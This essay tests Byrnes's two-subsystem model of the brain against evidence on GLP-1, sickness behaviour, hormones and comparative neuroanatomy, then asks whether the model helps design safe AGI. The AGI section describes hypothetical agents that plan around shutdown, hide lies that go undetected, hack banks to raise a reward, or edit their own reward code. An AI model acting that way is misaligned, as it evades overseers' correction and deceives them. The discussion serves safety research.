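GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, greatly reduce appetite. But the gut's own GLP-1 seems to have little control over what an animal wants. Licinio and Wong (2026), in *The brain geography of GLP-1*, note that the hormone lasts only one or two minutes in the blood. If half of it disappears every two minutes, about 0.1 percent remains after twenty. Beutler (2026), in *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis*, describes mice that lacked the gene for GLP-1 in the gut. They had almost none of the hormone in their blood, yet they ate as much and weighed the same as other mice.

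The brain makes its own GLP-1, mainly in cells in the NTS. *Nucleus accumbens GLP-1 signaling and its role in reward and metabolic regulation* reports that these cells connect directly to the nucleus accumbens and the VTA. In the VTA, the receptors are on inhibitory cells that regulate the dopamine signal to the accumbens. Blocking GLP-1 receptors in the accumbens makes rats eat more tasty food. GLP-1 can therefore change appetite by acting on a learning structure, but the natural signal comes from the brainstem, so it doesn't bypass the steering subsystem.

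Drugs such as semaglutide, which has a half-life of about a week, come from outside the body. Chen and Macosko point out that GLP-1 receptors occur on hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem and also in the accumbens, hippocampus and lateral septum, so the drug could be weakening a drive or acting on the learning subsystem.

Most of the evidence points to the drive. Injected drugs of this kind barely enter most deep parts of the brain and act mainly in and near the leaky regions. In the experiments that Beutler reviews, semaglutide no longer reduced the weight of obese mice after researchers destroyed the cells with GLP-1 receptors in and around the NTS and area postrema, but it still worked after they destroyed those in the arcuate nucleus. Related drugs stopped working when researchers removed the receptors from the brain's excitatory neurons, but not when they removed them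 from inhibitory ones. The output cells of the accumbens are inhibitory, so the receptors on them can't be essential for weight loss.

Learning structures may still contribute. Reducing the number of receptors in the lateral septum made one drug, liraglutide, somewhat less effective, and *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that one class of accumbens cells accounts for part of the drugs' effect on eating. These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile with the previous result, because most cells in the septum are inhibitory too. The contribution may be small enough for other cells to make up for its loss.

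Some newer GLP-1 drugs are pills made of smaller molecules that get further into the brain. NIH's *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 drugs penetrate deep into the brain to suppress cravings* describes a 2026 mouse study by Elizabeth Godschall and colleagues. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists identify hidden brain pathway behind GLP-1 weight loss effects*, they found that activating the central amygdala lowered dopamine release while mice ate for pleasure. Byrnes puts the central amygdala in the learning subsystem, so a pill that works there would change how rewarding food is without first going through the hypothalamus or brainstem. These drugs are artificial, so the result shows that such a bypass is possible but leaves open whether any natural hormone uses it.

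People regain weight after they stop taking semaglutide, which also suggests that the drug changes a signal without changing the rule. *Physiology of Weight Regain after Weight Loss* (van Baak and Mariman, 2025) describes a trial in which people lost 17 percent of their weight in 68 weeks on the drug. A year after stopping, they had regained about two thirds of what they had lost.

Part of the reason may lie outside the brain. Two years after surgery has made a person much thinner, many genes in their fat cells are still as active, or as inactive, as they were during obesity. In mice, some immune cells that obesity leaves behind in the fat promote weight regain, while others oppose it by making fat tissue burn more energy. If these lasting changes affected only metabolism, they would have no bearing on Byrnes's theory. If they also made the animal hungrier, a setting that influences a drive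 would be stored in fat, though a simple one, like the settings he already accepts in the hypothalamus.

### Why sick animals stop eating

Sick animals eat and drink little, move less and often seek warmth. In *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022) produced this state in mice by injecting LPS, a bacterial component that triggers the immune system without an infection. In the first day after the injection, the mice ate 0.4 grams of food instead of 4. They ate just as little even when the researchers had starved them beforehand or switched on their AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, so the response to infection can override hunger.

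The researchers used a genetic method that tags cells that are active at a given time so that a drug can reactivate them later. They tagged cells in the NTS and area postrema during the illness and reactivated them three weeks later, when the mice were healthy. Over the next 12 hours, those mice ate 0.05 grams, compared with 3.1 for controls. They also stopped drinking and moving, and their temperature fell. When the researchers inhibited the cells during a new dose of LPS, the mice ate 1.6 grams instead of 0.15.

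The immune system supplies only the trigger here, since the brainstem can produce the whole pattern without it. The cells don't need to have been through an illness either. Switching on every cell in the area that expresses the gene *Adcyap1* has the same effect, so the right cells can be identified in advance by their gene expression.

*A Preoptic Neuronal Population Controls Fever and Appetite During Sickness* (Osterhout, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) reports a second group of cells in the hypothalamus. Most lie within 0.2 millimetres of the base of the brain, beside the leaky blood vessels of the preoptic area. Nearby cells of other types, such as those lining the fluid-filled cavity, detect the immune signal and release chemicals that excite these neurons. Mice given LPS chose surroundings about 2 °C warmer than usual. Activating the neurons in healthy mice also made them seek warmth,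 raised their temperature and reduced their appetite. After the researchers destroyed the neurons, LPS no longer caused fever or warmth-seeking, but the mice still lost their appetite, presumably because the brainstem cells were intact.

During an infection, the immune system changes the temperature a mouse prefers, so it does more than give the brain information about the body. But an innate rule could easily make the mouse prefer more warmth when infected, and the cells that carry out this rule are in the steering subsystem, where Byrnes would expect them.

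### Inflammation that starts in the cortex

The insular cortex, which receives information about the state of the body, is harder to fit into this division. Koren, Krot and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering immunity*, gave mice a chemical that inflames the colon and tagged the insular cells that were active at the time. Four weeks later, after the mice had recovered, reactivating the tagged cells brought immune cells back into the lining of the colon and raised the levels of two inflammatory chemicals there. Immune cell populations in the blood and nearby lymph nodes did not change.

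Reactivating cells that the researchers had tagged before or after the inflammation had no such effect, and neither did activating about twice as many insular cells regardless of what they had responded to. In a second experiment, the team inflamed the lining of the abdomen instead, and reactivation produced changes like those the inflammation had caused. Some effects differed from the original ones in size or direction.

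*Insular cortex neurons encode and retrieve specific immune responses* (2021), the version published in *Cell*, describes the result as a memory. That may be right, but the insula could also contain cells wired from the start to detect and promote inflammation in the colon. Tagging would have picked out those cells even if the mouse had learned nothing. This alternative would be a bigger problem for Byrnes, because it would give the cortex a built-in response to a specific event in the body. Researchers could test it by blocking synaptic change in the insula during the first illness. If reactivating the tagged cells still inflamed the colon, the connection must have existed beforehand.

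Some immune responses clearly involve learning. In *Retrieval of conditioned immune response in male mice*, Kayyal, Cruciani and colleagues paired a taste with a substance that affects the immune system. The taste alone later produced an immune response, though no gene could have specified which taste would do so. The response came through a circuit linking the front of the insula, which represents tastes, to the back.

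If the cortex can inflame the colon, it can change b, the reward rule's input about the state of the body. Immune signals from the colon might then reach the brainstem and put the mouse off its food, although Koren and colleagues did not test this. Stress can create a similar loop. *Central neurons encode interleukin-1β signals and mediate stress-induced inflammation* (Hashimoto, Hepler and colleagues, 2026) describes cells near the pallidum that respond to the cytokine interleukin-1β. Reactivating these cells raised the level of another cytokine in the blood about tenfold, and restraining a mouse also activated them. An animal's expectations could therefore make it feel ill through their effects on its body. The reward rule would stay the same, but its input from the body would depend partly on what the cortex had learned.

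### Hormones and the wish to care for young

Virgin female rats usually avoid pups. In 1967, Jay Rosenblatt reported that they start to care for pups after living with them for about a week, even without their ovaries. In 1972, Joseph Terkel and Rosenblatt transfused virgins with blood from rats that had just given birth, and the virgins became maternal within about a day. The capacity for parental care is therefore already in the brain, and something in the blood makes it easier to trigger.

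Rachida Ammari and colleagues showed in 2023 where two pregnancy hormones, oestradiol and progesterone, have this effect in mice. Both act on a group of cells in the preoptic area, and mice in which these cells could not detect the hormones did not become more parental during pregnancy. Progesterone also rewired the cells permanently by giving them more excitatory inputs, which made their responses to pups stronger and more selective.

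The hormone changes the rule itself, and the change lasts after the hormone is gone, so the body does more here than supply an input. Chen and Macosko accept such changes. They name puberty and body fat as evolved triggers that shift the strength of competing drives, and they treat those strengths as variables, as Byrnes does. This account works as long as the hormone's effect is much the same in every mother and stores no information about her particular pups.

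The gonads also don't act independently. Puberty begins when the hypothalamus releases pulses of a hormone that acts through the pituitary gland to make the ovaries or testes produce their own hormones, so the brain is largely adjusting its own drives through the gonads. Pregnancy adds an outside influence. The placenta, which grows from the embryo, also releases hormones, so another individual's genes help adjust what the mother wants.

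### Can a reward function take inputs from anywhere?

Defenders of the division can reply that a reward function may take inputs from anywhere. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the part of a chess program that awards +1 for a win. That part needs the board position as an input, but the position doesn't determine the program's goal.

The trouble with this reply is that it could accommodate almost any finding. Suppose that the reward for contact with pups is

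r = w(h) · c

where c is the amount of contact and w its value, which depends on the level of a hormone h. If w is −1 before pregnancy and 3 after birth, two units of contact go from −2 to 6. A critic would say that the ovaries have changed the rat's goal. A defender would say that the function w(h) is the same as ever and only its input has changed. No experiment can decide between them, because they are describing the same facts.

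Defenders can make their claim testable only by adding that the genome fixes w(h) and that the body's signals contain only information that evolution could have prepared for. Sugar, sickness and motherhood seem to pass this test, but allergy does not. In 2023, Esther Florsheim and colleagues made mice allergic to a protein from egg white, and the mice began to avoid water that contained it. Mice lacking a certain kind of antibody, or the immune cells that carry it, did not avoid the water. Swallowing the protein activated the NTS, the parabrachial nucleus and the central amygdala, which are also involved when a mouse learns to avoid a food that made it ill.

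The immune system can learn to recognise a vast number of molecules, including many that no ancestor of the animal encountered. In the allergic mice, it had learned to treat egg white as harmful before the brain had any reason to avoid it. Byrnes could answer that the immune cells send only a general alarm, which the brain learns from as it does from nausea. That would be consistent with his claim that desires come from innate drives. But the information about which proteins are harmful would be in antibodies, so examining the two subsystems would not reveal it.

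## Do other vertebrates show the same division?

Byrnes's division resembles the triune brain theory, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. MacLean thought the human brain had evolved in three layers. The oldest was a "reptilian" brain, made up of the brainstem and the basal ganglia (chiefly the striatum and pallidum). Early mammals added the limbic system, which includes the hypothalamus, hippocampus and amygdala, and later mammals added the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes MacLean comparing the layers to three interconnected computers, each with its own intelligence and memory.

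The layers did not appear in that order. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the earliest jawed fish, which lived long before reptiles, already had basal ganglia. The old parts also kept evolving. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* describes nuclei that researchers have not seen in other species. Specialists in brain evolution reject the idea that new structures were simply added on top of old ones, but *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* reports that it is still common in introductory psychology textbooks.

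Byrnes admits that his division resembles MacLean's, but unlike MacLean he puts most of the basal ganglia on the learning side and the hypothalamus on the steering side. Treating both subsystems as equally ancient avoids MacLean's mistake about the order in which parts of the brain evolved. But it requires the early forebrain to have learned from scratch, which anatomy alone can't show.

### What lampreys share with mammals

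Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If lampreys and mammals share a feature, their common ancestor probably had it too.

Vertebrates share circuits for approach and escape. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes them in the lamprey's optic tectum, which corresponds to the superior colliculus in mammals. Each eye sends signals to the tectum on the opposite side, so a threat on the left activates the right tectum. Escape cells there signal to the swimming circuits on the right, which turns the animal away. Approach cells there signal to the circuits on the left, which turns the animal towards food on that side. Small objects activate the approach cells, while large looming ones also activate the escape cells, which have a higher threshold. Rodents have the same two arrangements, so this part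 of the steering subsystem seems ancient.

The lamprey's forebrain has the same two main divisions as ours, the pallium above and the subpallium below. The subpallium contains a striatum and pallidum whose circuits match those of mammals in every detail studied so far. The pallium has separate areas for vision, touch and movement. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* reports that the visual area contains an orderly map of what the eye sees. As in newborn monkeys, the wiring plan could produce such a map without any built-in content.

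Byrnes cites Cisek for the age of these structures, but Cisek describes their function differently. In Cisek's account, the early pallium contained circuits for particular kinds of action, such as eating and navigating, and the subpallium selected between them. Cisek also thinks the cortex of early mammals had simple detectors for "key stimuli", the specific cues that prompt an action. If those detectors worked without training, the early cortex was useful from the start.

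The two subsystems also don't match how the brain's regions evolved from one another. According to Cisek, the ancestors of vertebrates had little more than a rudimentary hypothalamus attached to a hindbrain and spinal cord. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex, grew out of the hypothalamic region as an area for smell. The cerebellum grew out of the hindbrain, probably between 500 and 450 million years ago. Grouping regions by descent would therefore put the cortex with the hypothalamus and the cerebellum with the rest of the hindbrain, but Byrnes splits each pair between the two subsystems.

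Gene activity provides similar evidence. In *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023) sorted 159,381 cells from the brains of adult and larval sea lampreys. The adults' neurons fell into two main groups, one from the telencephalon and hypothalamus and the other from the thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The mouse brain is organised very similarly. Lamanna and colleagues found no cerebellar cells in the lamprey and concluded that the ancestral vertebrate probably had none. If so, the cerebellum, one of the main parts of the learning subsystem, evolved after the earliest vertebrates.

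### What young fish learn, and where

Zebrafish larvae are transparent and begin to learn within about a week of fertilisation, so researchers can watch most of the brain during learning. In 2011, Aizenberg and Schuman paired a moving spot of light with a touch until larvae responded more strongly to the light. Damage to the cerebellum impaired this learning. Learning in fish is therefore not confined to the pallium, which is consistent with Byrnes's division because he includes the cerebellum in the learning subsystem.

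The role of the habenula, a small structure beside the thalamus, is harder to interpret. Suresh Jesuthasan and colleagues reported in 2010 that larvae learn to avoid a light that signals a mild shock, but not if a toxin has silenced cells in the upper habenula. The habenula influences the cells that release serotonin and dopamine, so the toxin may have blocked a training signal rather than disabled the place where the memory forms.

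The tectum can also store information. In 2008, Germán Sumbre and colleagues showed zebrafish larvae a stimulus at regular intervals of several seconds, and groups of tectal cells kept up the rhythm for a while after the stimulus stopped. The tectum could do this by storing a single number, the length of the interval. It would be a serious problem for Byrnes's theory if larvae without a working pallium or cerebellum could still learn which of many arbitrary shapes was dangerous. Zebrafish suit this test because a laser can destroy selected cells and leave the tectum intact.

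Goldfish that have lost the whole telencephalon can still learn simple conditioned responses, but they are poor at learning where things are. Similarly, in mammals the cerebellum can learn a conditioned blink without the cortex or hippocampus.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

The pallium looks very different across land vertebrates. In mammals, most of it is neocortex. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes a layered sheet in reptiles, above a region of clustered cells called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Birds have a large dorsal ventricular ridge with a region called the hyperpallium above it, and neither has the six layers found in mammals.

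Yet birds and mammals process sights and sounds through similar chains of cells. Some cells receive signals from the thalamus, others combine them, and others send the result out of the pallium. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten proposed that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor, according to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested this by comparing how the circuits develop. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then looked at where those neurons had settled. The cells that receive signals from the thalamus formed first in the chick's ridge, whereas in mice other cortical cells form before them. The ridge also develops from the ventral pallium,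 which in mammals mostly produces smell cortex and part of the amygdala, while the neocortex develops from the dorsal pallium. Geckos have an upper circuit that develops like the neocortex and a lower one that develops like the chick's ridge.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately. This conclusion depends on their assumption that inherited circuits must also develop in the same way, which some biologists reject. But they had already found that the cerebellum's cells form in much the same order across these groups, so the method can detect shared inheritance where it exists.

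Two other studies published in *Science* in 2025 suggest that some of the cell types are inherited. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal region have diverged. It also reports that the hyperpallium and part of the ridge begin in different places but become more alike late in development. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compares the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active. By this measure, neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the ridge, are most similar to those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals most likely evolved their sensory circuits separately, using some of the same kinds of cell.

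In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who took part in the chick study, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison helps Byrnes, whose division depends on what circuits do, not on their ancestry. If two lineages arrived at the same circuit, it is probably good at something both needed. But that could be sorting sights and sounds, which is useful whether or not the circuit starts out untrained. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' mathematical model can't settle this. It shows that circuits with different histories could develop similar spontaneous activity, but it assumes random connections within and between regions.

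### Birds that learn without cortical columns

Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in pigeons, then traced individual connections in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory areas they found repeated columns of connected cells crossing layer-like bands, much as in the neocortex. They thought birds and mammals had probably inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, but the newer work on development makes that less likely.

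The areas that combine information from several senses do not have this regular grid. One of them, the nidopallium caudolaterale, does much the same job in birds as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, according to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. Flexible behaviour therefore doesn't require cortical columns. This weakens any inference from a region's regular structure to how it learns, but it doesn't contradict Byrnes, who allows for many learning algorithms.

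Songbirds provide more direct evidence of a division of labour, because they use different pathways for innate calls and learned songs. *Analogies of human speech and bird song* explains that innate calls in all birds depend on a pathway from the midbrain to the lower brainstem, while songbirds learn their songs through a loop that connects the pallium, basal ganglia and thalamus.

But the training signal for song may not come from the brainstem. Mackevicius, Happ and Fee (2020), in *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables*, recorded from NIf, a region of the pallium, in young songbirds. Cells there fired at the start of syllables, both when the bird babbled and when it listened to its tutor. In their computer model, hearing the tutor leaves a pattern for each syllable in NIf, and these patterns later train the circuit that produces the song. Byrnes's imaginary bird has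 a brainstem that can already recognise a good song, whereas the bird in the NIf model learns what to aim for from its tutor. An innate drive could still make it want to imitate the tutor.

### The fly's mushroom body

Byrnes suggests that the mushroom body, the fruit fly's learning centre, is homologous to the cortex, meaning that both descend from the same structure in an ancestor that lived about 700 million years ago. The best support for this is a 2010 study by Raju Tomer and colleagues, which found that the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm have patterns of gene activity like those of the vertebrate pallium.

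Cisek's history makes the simplest form of this idea hard to believe because, on his account, the ancestors of vertebrates had no cortex to pass on. They might have had genes that later vertebrates used to build one, but shared genes would not show that the older tissue learned from scratch.

The mushroom body also resembles the cerebellum. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as structures that evolved separately but share the same plan. The fly's Kenyon cells correspond to the cerebellum's granule cells, and both form an "expansion layer" with far more cells than inputs. Each Kenyon cell receives about seven of these inputs and each granule cell about four, and the connections are largely unstructured.

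A fly has roughly 50 kinds of smell input. If each Kenyon cell sampled seven different kinds, the number of possible combinations would be

50! / (7! × 43!) = 99,884,400

Each side of the fly's brain has only about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so two cells would rarely receive the same combination of inputs. Two similar smells would then activate somewhat different sets of cells, and the fly could learn to approach one and avoid the other.

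In the classical theory, all learning happens at the connections to the output cells, but Rudelt and colleagues review evidence that the expansion layer changes too. After flies or honeybees smell an odour paired with sugar a few times, their Kenyon cells respond more strongly to the odour for at least 5 to 15 minutes. Longer training changes the structure of the connections. In the cerebellum, inputs to granule cells can strengthen or weaken, and nicotine can turn weakening into strengthening.

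The expansion layer is therefore not fixed, but Byrnes's argument only requires it to start out random. The changes even support his argument, because they add another place where experience is stored. But they also make learning harder, since an output cell that has learned what a pattern means may have to relearn it when the pattern changes.

### What brain proportions can show

Byrnes also argues from the size of the telencephalon, which makes up a larger share of the brain in animals that behave more flexibly. If that share is S, the ratio of telencephalon to the rest of the brain is S / (1 − S).

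| Animal | Telencephalon's share of the brain | Units of telencephalon per unit of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
| Certain parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |

The pattern suggests that flexible behaviour benefits from a large telencephalon. But the telencephalon's share of the brain doesn't measure total size, and the parrots, with far smaller brains, have a share close to that of chimpanzees. A larger share can also hide growth in the rest of the brain. If a human brain has a volume of 1,350 millilitres and a chimpanzee's 400, the human telencephalon is about 3.7 times as large, but the rest of the brain is also about twice as large.

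The telencephalon also only partly matches the learning subsystem. It includes the pallidum, which Byrnes assigns partly to steering, and excludes the cerebellum. In elephantnose fish, which sense their surroundings with electricity, the cerebellum is the largest part of the brain, so the telencephalon's share would greatly underestimate how much of the brain learns. Volume also can't show whether a structure's contents are innate or learned, because a cortex full of innate detectors might also need to be large.

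### Ancestry or algorithm?

The comparative evidence moderately supports a division by algorithm. Flies and vertebrates both combine circuits suited to learning arbitrary associations with more direct routes for innate responses, though they may have evolved the learning circuits separately. Byrnes suggests the roundworm *C. elegans* as a possible third case, because it has one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses, but he doesn't know whether the first learns from scratch. The evidence doesn't support a division by ancestry, because the cortex is more closely related to the hypothalamus than to the cerebellum.

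The same uncertainty applies to the pallium of early vertebrates, and lampreys could help to resolve it. Their larvae live buried in mud for years, and their eyes mature only when they become adults. Researchers could keep some lampreys in the dark during this change and record from the visual area of the pallium when they first see light. If its cells already distinguished a looming predator from other shapes, and still did so with the tectum silenced, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's account of the early pallium. If the cells responded only to where things were, and experience determined which shapes they came to recognise, that would support his account directly, which anatomy can't do.

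## Is the two-part model still useful for designing safe AGI?

Engineers building an AGI could take from Byrnes a way of arranging a machine's motives. They would not have to copy the cortical amygdala, so they would not need to know which subsystem it belongs to. Only some mistakes in his map of the brain would matter for their purpose.

He claims that a brain-like AGI would have an explicit reward function that its designers would choose, and that they could learn what to put in it by studying the innate circuits behind human kindness and conscience. The first claim is about software that people would write, so it could be true even if much of the anatomy is wrong. The second depends on the anatomy being roughly right, because researchers have to know where to look.

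### A slot for the reward function

Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a reward function is a tiny part of a program's code but has an enormous influence on what the program does. If someone swapped the rewards for winning and losing in the game-playing program AlphaZero, the same learning algorithm would get better at losing.

Byrnes uses a related program, MuZero, to argue that intelligence doesn't produce good motives by itself. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start pursuing justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells for parenting and sociability in the rodent hypothalamus as readily as those for aggression.

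MuZero shows that this kind of learner needs a reward, but not that every learner does. A language model trained only to predict human writing can produce a plea for justice without receiving a reward. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to machines that learn mainly by reinforcement, as he believes brains do.

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* sorts the drives that designers might install into three groups. A few, such as curiosity, may be necessary for a machine to become intelligent. Human social drives are probably not, since some people with almost no conscience are highly intelligent. The third group contains drives that no animal has, such as one to increase the balance of a particular bank account. Byrnes expects companies to combine curiosity with these invented drives, because they are easy to write and would work well at first. The bank-balance drive would fail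 once the machine was clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

Programmers now deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes thinks this will stop working when an agent can foresee that its programmers may switch it off and plan around them. A careful upbringing would not be enough either, because a machine that kept learning would eventually settle on whatever behaviour worked best in the real world, given its reward function. Designers also can't simply penalise bad behaviour, because a penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so it also penalises getting caught.

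Byrnes thinks better reward functions must exist because people have one. Most people don't betray an absent friend whenever they could get away with it. But people also wage war and favour their own groups, so the human reward function is at best a partial success.

### What the brain could teach engineers

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk focuses on how an innate reward could respond to learned ideas. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, but no gene contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, make this possible. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for crying. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken. In time, the thought of a situation can trigger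 an innate reaction, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of that situation.

Laughter is the best-developed example. Byrnes suggests circuits in the hypothalamus make a young animal laugh when there are slight signs of danger, such as tickling, but the animal is otherwise safe. A Thought Assessor that learned to predict laughter during peekaboo could later respond to a joke.

Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. Marblestone finds some support for this in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body. He also points to songbirds. When a young bird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its tutor's song, and when it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A brain can therefore compute a reward from something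 it has learned, and a description of the bird's innate circuits would not reveal which song it was trying to sing.

Marblestone hopes researchers can discover which steering signals make people want to help each other, then use the same principles in a machine. They could start by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He expects this to require very large brain-mapping projects and warns that a method that works on humans might not work on a superintelligence.

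*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) calls Byrnes's series a valuable synthesis. It doesn't evaluate the series separately because the series overlaps with other proposals for discovering the brain's reward functions, which the paper describes as promising but difficult. Marblestone co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on his essay.

The two-part model might still help engineers design safer AGI. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If its reward worked like hunger, each additional paperclip would be worth less to it, so it would have less reason to continue. Designers could also leave out unwanted human drives, such as aggression and the pursuit of power.

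Nobody can yet read the brain's reward function. One way to infer it is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity is most like the brain's. But quite different objectives can fit equally well. For example, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Scores on a standard set of comparisons for vision had hardly improved in six years.

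Researchers can also try to infer rewards from behaviour, but current methods work only on small problems. Inferring them from dopamine has another weakness, because different rewards can produce the same prediction error.

The innate circuits behind human social motives may not be compact either. Chen and Macosko think researchers will have to describe thousands of cell types one by one, and Byrnes concedes that the social circuits could be "a frightfully complicated mess". But the circuits only have to be small enough to study. If they involved 100 cell types, there would be 9,900 possible one-way connections between types. Studying these would take experimenters a great deal of work, but there are far fewer of them than the about 100 trillion synapses in the human neocortex.

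### What the safety argument needs

The division helps designers only if a machine's goals trace back to a part that is small, that people can inspect, and that the learner can rewrite only within limits. A part as large as the trained network would be no easier to understand than the network. If the learner could rewrite the part freely, designers who inspected it before the machine started work would learn little about the machine's later goals.

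The argument holds even if the anatomical borders are inexact, because programmers could still read a reward function spread over several files. The reward part also doesn't have to be nearly independent of the learner in Simon's sense, since the two can exchange signals constantly while the rule stays the same. Plasticity in the hypothalamus is compatible with the argument too, because experience can change a setting as long as the code limits the change.

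Meeting these conditions would only ensure that designers know what reward they have chosen, not that the machine is safe. The bank-balance drive is short, readable and fixed, yet Byrnes considers drives of that kind the worst.

### A reward with limits that a designer can read

A reward can change from negative to positive and still be predictable. Suppose an agent values a fight at w − 1.2, where 1.2 is the penalty for fighting and w starts at 1.0. A fight is initially worth −0.2, so the agent retreats when it can. When it can't, it fights, and each win adds 0.1 to w, up to a maximum of 1.5. A fight is worth 0 after two wins and 0.1 after three, at which point the agent begins to choose fights, much as mice do after a series of victories.

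The agent's behaviour has reversed, but its designer could have foreseen this. Whatever happens to the agent, w stays between 1.0 and 1.5, so a fight is worth between −0.2 and +0.3. A designer who didn't want the agent to choose fights could see the problem in the code and fix it by lowering the maximum value of w to 1.1.

Now let the reward include an output of the trained network:

value = w − 1.2 + f(x)

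Here x is the situation, and f(x) might be the network's estimate of how much the agent's friends would admire it for fighting. The network learns f from experience, so the designer can no longer read a range from the code. Forcing f to stay between −1 and 1 would restore a range, from −1.2 to +1.3, but it would be of little use because the agent could still be strongly attracted to fighting or strongly averse to it, depending on the situation and the trained weights.

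Byrnes thinks human social drives work in this less predictable way. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, he points out that people feel bad about the suffering of a friend who is far away, so their reward must respond to thoughts and not only to what they see and hear. This could also be why many people are honest in private, since a reward that responds to thoughts might punish a lie that nobody detects, while one based only on outward behaviour can't. Responding to thoughts makes the reward hard to predict, but it may be necessary for good behaviour when nobody is watching.

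In his model, the brain limits when a trained network learns, but not what it can output. The network learns only when the brainstem detects other people by simple cues such as faces and voices, but it still produces output when those cues are absent.

Suppose the network has learned to respond to a friend's suffering with −1, and each update moves its response 2 percent of the way towards the brainstem's signal, which is 0 when nobody is there. If learning continued all the time, 100 thoughts about an absent friend would weaken the response to about −0.13 (−0.98¹⁰⁰), whereas it would stay at −1 if learning stopped in the friend's absence.

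A designer who copied this arrangement could not tell the range of f from the code, but could tell when f learns and which signal trains it. That might be enough to stop the learner from rewriting the reward without limit. Nobody has shown that this would work in a machine, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. The network might also apply what it learned to the wrong things. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for people.

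An agent might also change its reward deliberately. Byrnes compares this to an alcoholic taking disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. The person still finds alcohol rewarding but has learned to expect harm from it, so they act to change the reward. A machine that could edit its own code could raise the maximum value of w in the same way, however clearly the designer had written it.

### Which objections would do the most damage?

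The fighting agent also gives a way to compare the objections from biology. The table ranks them by how much each would weaken the engineering argument if it were true of a brain-like AGI.

| If this were true | What would happen to the fighting agent | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rewrites the reward rule itself | The formula in the code would no longer describe the reward | Severe |
| Learned goals become independent of reward, as an imprinted chick's attachment or an old habit might | Lowering w would not stop an experienced fighter | Severe |
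| Learned signals feed into the reward | The reward would include f(x) | Serious, unless designers can control how f learns |
| The reward part learns about individuals, as the hypothalamus may do with rivals | Each opponent would have its own w, still between 1.0 and 1.5 | Moderate |
| Some innate responses are in the learning part | The code would contain another fixed term, in a different place | Small, if designers know about it |
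| Signals from the body change the strength of drives | w would also depend on a sensor | Small, if designers limit the sensor's effect |
| The hypothalamus is plastic, or its borders are unclear | Nothing new, since w already changes | None |

The best evidence against Byrnes's account of the hypothalamus is the mouse that learns to avoid one particular winner, but it only moderately weakens the model's usefulness for designing safe AGI. With 20 opponents and six possible values of w for each, the agent could end up in any of 6²⁰ states, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The designer could not predict which opponents it would choose to fight, but in every state, a fight with any opponent would still be worth between −0.2 and +0.3.

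Goals that become independent of reward are harder to guard against than a reward rule that changes. Engineers can try to put the reward code where the learner can't alter it, which evolution could not do with a brain. But the trained network could still pursue something after the reward for it had gone. Experiments on whether an imprinted chick still follows its red box after losing its drive for company therefore matter more to engineers than experiments on whether synapses in the hypothalamus change.

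The ranking would be different for researchers who wanted to copy human social motives. An innate response in the amygdala would be a much bigger problem for them, because they would miss it if they searched only the hypothalamus and brainstem. They might then unknowingly build a machine that lacks something human kindness depends on.

### Do language models need a steering subsystem?

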